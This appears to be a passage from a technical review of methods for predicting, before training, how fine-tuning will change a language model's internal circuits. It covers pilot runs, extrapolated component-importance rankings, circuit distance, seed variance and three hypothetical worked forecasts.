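The estimates come from 1,500 fine-tuning runs for each task and pilot length. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, the base model and the data largely determined the final score, so a pilot added little. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a short pilot gave unstable predictions. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, even a long pilot hardly helped. The estimates describe how much results vary between runs, not the error an actual forecaster would make.

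*From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines the task of estimating, before training begins, the probability that fine-tuning will cause unintended behaviour, such as biased or unsafe answers. The estimate uses the base model and the whole dataset. According to the paper, neither human annotators nor leading language models can reliably find the warning signs in the data. Even a correct forecast of biased answers would not show whether they came from an existing mechanism or a new one.

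*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) comes closer to predicting the outcome from a model's mechanisms. Its models learned two tasks, copy-first and copy-last, and then learned to refuse one of them. Models with more specialised circuits for the two tasks were less likely to also refuse the other task, and this correlation held across a range of training settings. Researchers can measure circuit separation before fine-tuning, so it could serve as an early indicator of unwanted side effects.

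### Forecasting which components will matter

To protect a model's other skills, some methods find the components that matter for a task and train only those. But a search of the base model finds the components it uses now, and the fine-tuned model may use others. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore estimates how much each component will matter after training.

The first step is a pilot run, one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the planned learning rate. Subtracting the original weights $\theta$ from the pilot's final weights $\theta'$ gives $\Delta\theta=\theta'-\theta$, the direction in which training starts to move the model.

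They measure a component's importance by its attribution-patching score, $E(\theta)$. The score depends on the weights, so it has a gradient with respect to them,

$$S(\theta)=\nabla_\theta E(\theta).$$

A small movement $\Delta\theta$ changes the score by about $S(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$. If full fine-tuning moves the weights $K$ times as far in the same direction, the score at the end is approximately

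$$E(\theta)+\tfrac12\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta .$$

This is the trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the start and end of the path and multiplies the result by the path's length.

For example, suppose a component scores 0.2 in the base model, and a movement the size of the pilot's would raise its score by 0.01 at the start of the path and 0.03 at the end. With $K=40$, its forecast score is $0.2+\tfrac12(0.01+0.03)\times40=1.0$. Another component scores 0.6 in the base model but loses 0.005 with each such movement, so its forecast score is 0.4. The second component matters more in the base model, but the forecast ranks it below the first.

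Nobody knows $K$ in advance, so Chen, Zhu and Wang draw ten values from a range, average the resulting scores and rank the components. They avoid computing the second derivatives in $S$ by using the difference between the pilot model's gradients and the base model's. They then either train only the top 20% of individual weights and freeze the rest, or use LoRA with higher ranks for the more important matrices.

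To see which steps help, they trained Mistral-7B on the same data with different ways of choosing the weights. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| What they trained | Logic | Language tasks | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 69.3 | 94.0 | 15.7 | 71.8 |
| A random selection | 88.3 | 95.0 | 43.8 | 76.4 |
| Top-ranked in the base model | 87.5 | 95.5 | 55.8 | 83.5 |
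| Top-ranked in the pilot model | 92.8 | 96.1 | 87.2 | 99.6 |
| Top-ranked in the forecast | 98.5 | 96.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

(In the LoRA column, the ranking sets how large an update each matrix gets. The paper's main results give the forecast 86.3% on the language tasks, ten points less than the ablation does.)

On arithmetic, ranking individual weights in the pilot model instead of the base model gained 31 points, and extrapolating from the pilot gained another 12. With LoRA, extrapolating added almost nothing, although its advantage grew on problems with more digits or more steps.

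These gains are hard to interpret because ordinary full fine-tuning scored only 15.7% on arithmetic questions with seven options, where guessing would score about 14%. Full fine-tuning of this model evidently failed at the learning rate and number of passes used, and even training a random 20% of the weights worked much better. The gains might have been much smaller compared with a full run that used better settings.

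The most direct test of the forecast compares it with the model after full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of the fully tuned model's 50 most important components that also rank in the top 50 by each method:

| Task | Base model | Pilot model | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated pattern | 22 | 18 | 28 |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 18 | 22 | 36 |
| Name task | 20 | 22 | 32 |
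| Complete a Python docstring | 24 | 22 | 28 |

Mistral-7B has roughly 4,200 such components, so a random selection would share about 1%. The forecast is much better than chance and better than the base model's own ranking, but it misses about two thirds of the components. Two full runs with different seeds might not agree on their top 50 either, and without that comparison it isn't clear how high the overlap could go. Chen, Zhu and Wang repeated the forecast with different random choices, and the rankings correlated at 0.83 or more, which shows that the forecast is stable but doesn't measure its accuracy.

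The method also depends partly on the outcome it forecasts, because the researchers found a good range for $K$ by comparing forecasts with fully fine-tuned models. The best values were 10 to 80 for tasks on which the base model scored near zero and 0 to 10 for tasks it already did fairly well. They later trained a small network to choose $K$ from the base model's activations, but they trained it on overlap with fully tuned models too. All their tasks have single-token answers, so it isn't known whether the method works for longer outputs such as essays or worked solutions.

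A component can stay important while its job changes, so predicting its importance is not enough to predict whether fine-tuning will reuse, wrap or replace a mechanism. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on wrong names, several heads stayed in the circuit but reversed their function.

The method might still give a warning: if the components that matter in the base model differ greatly from those in the forecast, fine-tuning may be about to reorganise the mechanism. This inference is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. For the highest-ranked components, the extrapolated part of the score was at least ten times as large as the part from the base model, and it grows with $K$. Tasks with low starting accuracy get larger values of $K$, so the overlap between their base and forecast components might be low simply because of how the method works. It is also hard to choose a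 threshold from the observed overlaps. On the name task, the base model's ranking shared only 20% of its top components with the fully tuned model's, although GPT-2 Small clearly kept its original mechanism when fine-tuned on this task.

The extrapolation also assumes that the weights move in a straight line during training. This is its main assumption, and it should hold best in lazy training, where the old features survive, and worst when the model has to build new ones, which is the case a forecaster needs to detect. A simpler method would load the weights $\theta+K\Delta\theta$ and measure the importance scores directly. It would still assume a straight path but avoid the trapezoidal rule. The ablation doesn't include this method.

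### Why circuits found in advance mislead

Three of the same researchers had already studied the problem with ranking components in the base model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task while also training them to keep their ability on another, usually science questions. They searched for the new task's circuit repeatedly during training and measured how far it had moved by adding up the changes in every edge's effect, a sum they call the circuit distance.

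Edges belonging to attention heads changed more than those belonging to MLP blocks. Starting competence mattered too, as these averages over three tasks per row show (distances are in units of $10^{-5}$):

| Starting accuracy in Mistral-7B | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Above 70% | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 100% (only questions it already got right) | 0.97 | 0.82 |

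This comes closest, in a model of this size, to the matched comparison of strong and weak competence that the entity-tracking and arithmetic studies lacked. It suggests that weak competence leads to more change, at least in attention, and that some change happens even when the model has no mistakes to correct. But the tasks differ between rows, and the measure doesn't separate reuse from replacement. If fine-tuning doubled the effect of every edge in the old circuit, the distance would be large even though every component still did the same job.

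Some of the difference may also be noise. The researchers found circuits on two random subsets of the same data and correlated their edge rankings. For attention, the correlation was 0.45 to 0.53 on tasks the model was initially bad at and 0.68 to 0.85 on tasks it was initially good at. Circuit searches are less consistent for weak skills, which would raise the measured distance even if the circuits had not changed.

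The amount of data had little effect on distance. Attention distance stayed between 1.50 and 1.57 across fine-tuning runs on 500 to 100,000 examples of the name task. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a larger dataset alone doesn't reorganise a circuit.

Chen, Chen and colleagues then tested whether knowing the base model's circuit helps with fine-tuning. They identified 800 important components before training, froze the others and fine-tuned the model. This worked better than training everything, but no better than training 800 components chosen at random. They argue that the search misses components that fine-tuning would have used, and that freezing them prevents the model from adapting naturally. The benefit probably comes from training fewer parameters, regardless of which ones.

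They suggest that earlier studies found an advantage because they mostly dealt with stored facts, which depend on MLP blocks, and those blocks change less. In their own test, training a model to forget biological facts succeeded 73.6% of the time with the located components and 71.6% with random ones. For forgetting how to continue a repeated pattern, the rates were 95.5% and 95.2%. The two-point difference on facts is weak support for this explanation. The later ablation also complicates the main finding, because on arithmetic, choosing components by the base model's ranking beat choosing them at random by 12 points. The value of an old circuit may depend on how much of the model one trains and which components one counts.

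In a final test, the researchers ran ordinary fine-tuning first, found the circuit in the finished model, and used it to choose which components of the base model to train. This did substantially better on arithmetic than choosing them with the base model's circuit. Accurately predicting the final circuit before training would therefore be useful, but this method can't do that because it finds the circuit only after fine-tuning.

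Any such forecast is also only as reliable as the circuits used to grade it. Li and Subramani tracked circuits through the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. On the name task, their measure of how much the model needs the circuit was between 50 and 70% for most of pretraining, but only 9 to 13% after two short final stages with a falling learning rate. In those final stages, removing a circuit of 10% of the components did no more damage on the colour-copying task than removing a random 10%. A forecast could match such a circuit perfectly and still reveal little about how the model does the task.

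### Runs that differ only in the random seed

Even someone who knows the model, the data and the training recipe exactly may not be able to predict the result of a single run, because training involves chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

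All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. The researchers then tested them on examples where simple rules, such as looking for shared words, give wrong answers. On pairs of sentences that only swap subject and object, like the earlier example about the lawyer and the judge, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%. The ordinary test scores would not have revealed this difference between the models.

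Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss along the straight line between the weights of pairs of the same 100 models. The loss stayed low between two models that relied on overlapping words and between two that used sentence structure, but it rose between models from different groups. Knowing which group a model was connected to predicted its strategy much better than the sharpness of its solution did. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the groups found by connectivity and the groups found by behaviour as essentially the same.

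Juneja and colleagues also followed models through training on a second task, detecting duplicate questions. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved into the larger group, which generalised better, but those near the centre of a group moved further into it. They suggest that one could detect a model's final strategy early in training. This would require several runs, since the groups only appear when models are compared with one another.

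Neither study looked for circuits. BERT probably already represented both the words and their order, so the seed may have determined which of two pretrained abilities the model used, and fine-tuning may not have replaced either. Still, chance limits the best possible score. If a share $q$ of runs wraps the old mechanism and the rest reuse it, the best forecast before training assigns those probabilities, and its average Brier score is $2q(1-q)$. With $q=0.3$, that is 0.42, not much better than the 0.67 from assigning each outcome a probability of one third.

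A pilot with a different seed can help estimate $q$, but it can't show which strategy the full run will end with. If ten pilots all end with the same strategy, up to 26% of runs could still end with another (at 95% confidence). A pilot is more informative if it is the beginning of the full run.

Some models need more pilot runs than others because their results vary more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each to detect paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-Base and 2.24 for BERT-Large. Language models that answer in text don't need a new classifier with random starting weights, but the order of the training examples still varies between runs.

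### Three worked forecasts

The following three hypothetical runs fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The first trains it to sort a company's emails into five departments. The second trains it to judge whether a contract clause allows subletting, using data in which nearly every clause that allows it contains the word "consent". The third trains it to do arithmetic in base 7. Each pilot is the first 30 steps of a run, and the noise row uses the $\eta\sqrt{t}$ law, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is the number of steps.

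| Indicator | Emails | Contract clauses | Base-7 arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with worked examples in the prompt | 84% (guessing: 20%) | 58% (guessing: 50%) | 3% |
| Probe for the information the task needs | 91% | 66% | No better than guessing |
| Closest familiar task | Sorting texts by topic | Answering questions about a text | Ordinary arithmetic |
| Learning rate and steps | $10^{-5}$, 600 | $10^{-6}$, 2,000 | $10^{-4}$, 200,000 |
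| Movement from noise, relative to emails | 1 | 0.2 | 180 |
| Pilot accuracy on typical new examples | 89% | 94% | 4% |
| Pilot accuracy where the likely shortcut fails | 87% | 12% | Not tested |
| **Forecast: reuse / wrapping / replacement** | **75 / 20 / 5%** | **20 / 70 / 10%** | **5 / 25 / 70%** |

For the emails, all the indicators point against replacement, since the model can already do most of the task and the run is short and gentle. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether the model will reuse its existing mechanism as it is or add a small wrapper that translates topics into the names of the company's departments.

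For the contract clauses, the indicators conflict. The pilot's 94% looks like a strong existing ability, but the model was barely better than guessing before training, and its accuracy drops sharply when the word "consent" is misleading. The word is much easier to extract than the meaning of the clause, and in experiments by Lovering and colleagues, relative ease of extraction predicted which feature models used. The low learning rate makes the model more likely to keep its general reading ability and add a rule about one word. Adding clauses in which the word misleads would probably change this forecast more than adjusting the number of steps.

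Base-7 arithmetic resembles a familiar task, which favors reuse, but almost all the other evidence is against it. The model might wrap ordinary addition by converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting back, so wrapping gets a 25% probability. The failed pilot is weak evidence, because uncertainty may shrink slowly on arithmetic. The high learning rate and long training run matter more, since noise could erode the old representations even if the model relies on them at first. The forecaster should also expect damage to ordinary arithmetic.

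These probabilities are judgements based on uncalibrated indicators. Accuracy before training is the best-supported indicator, because Jain and colleagues controlled it directly and the circuit distances in Mistral-7B are consistent with their results. It can mislead when the prompt's format hides an ability. The planned learning rate and number of steps predict the direction of change well in small models, but the thresholds for larger models are unknown.

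A pilot is useful mainly when the forecaster tests it on examples that would expose a shortcut, and only for tasks that the model learns quickly. A successful probe is weaker evidence, because the model may not use what the probe finds. Similarity between tasks is the weakest evidence when it is judged by wording alone. Accuracy with worked examples, the probe and the pilot partly measure the same thing, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent tests.
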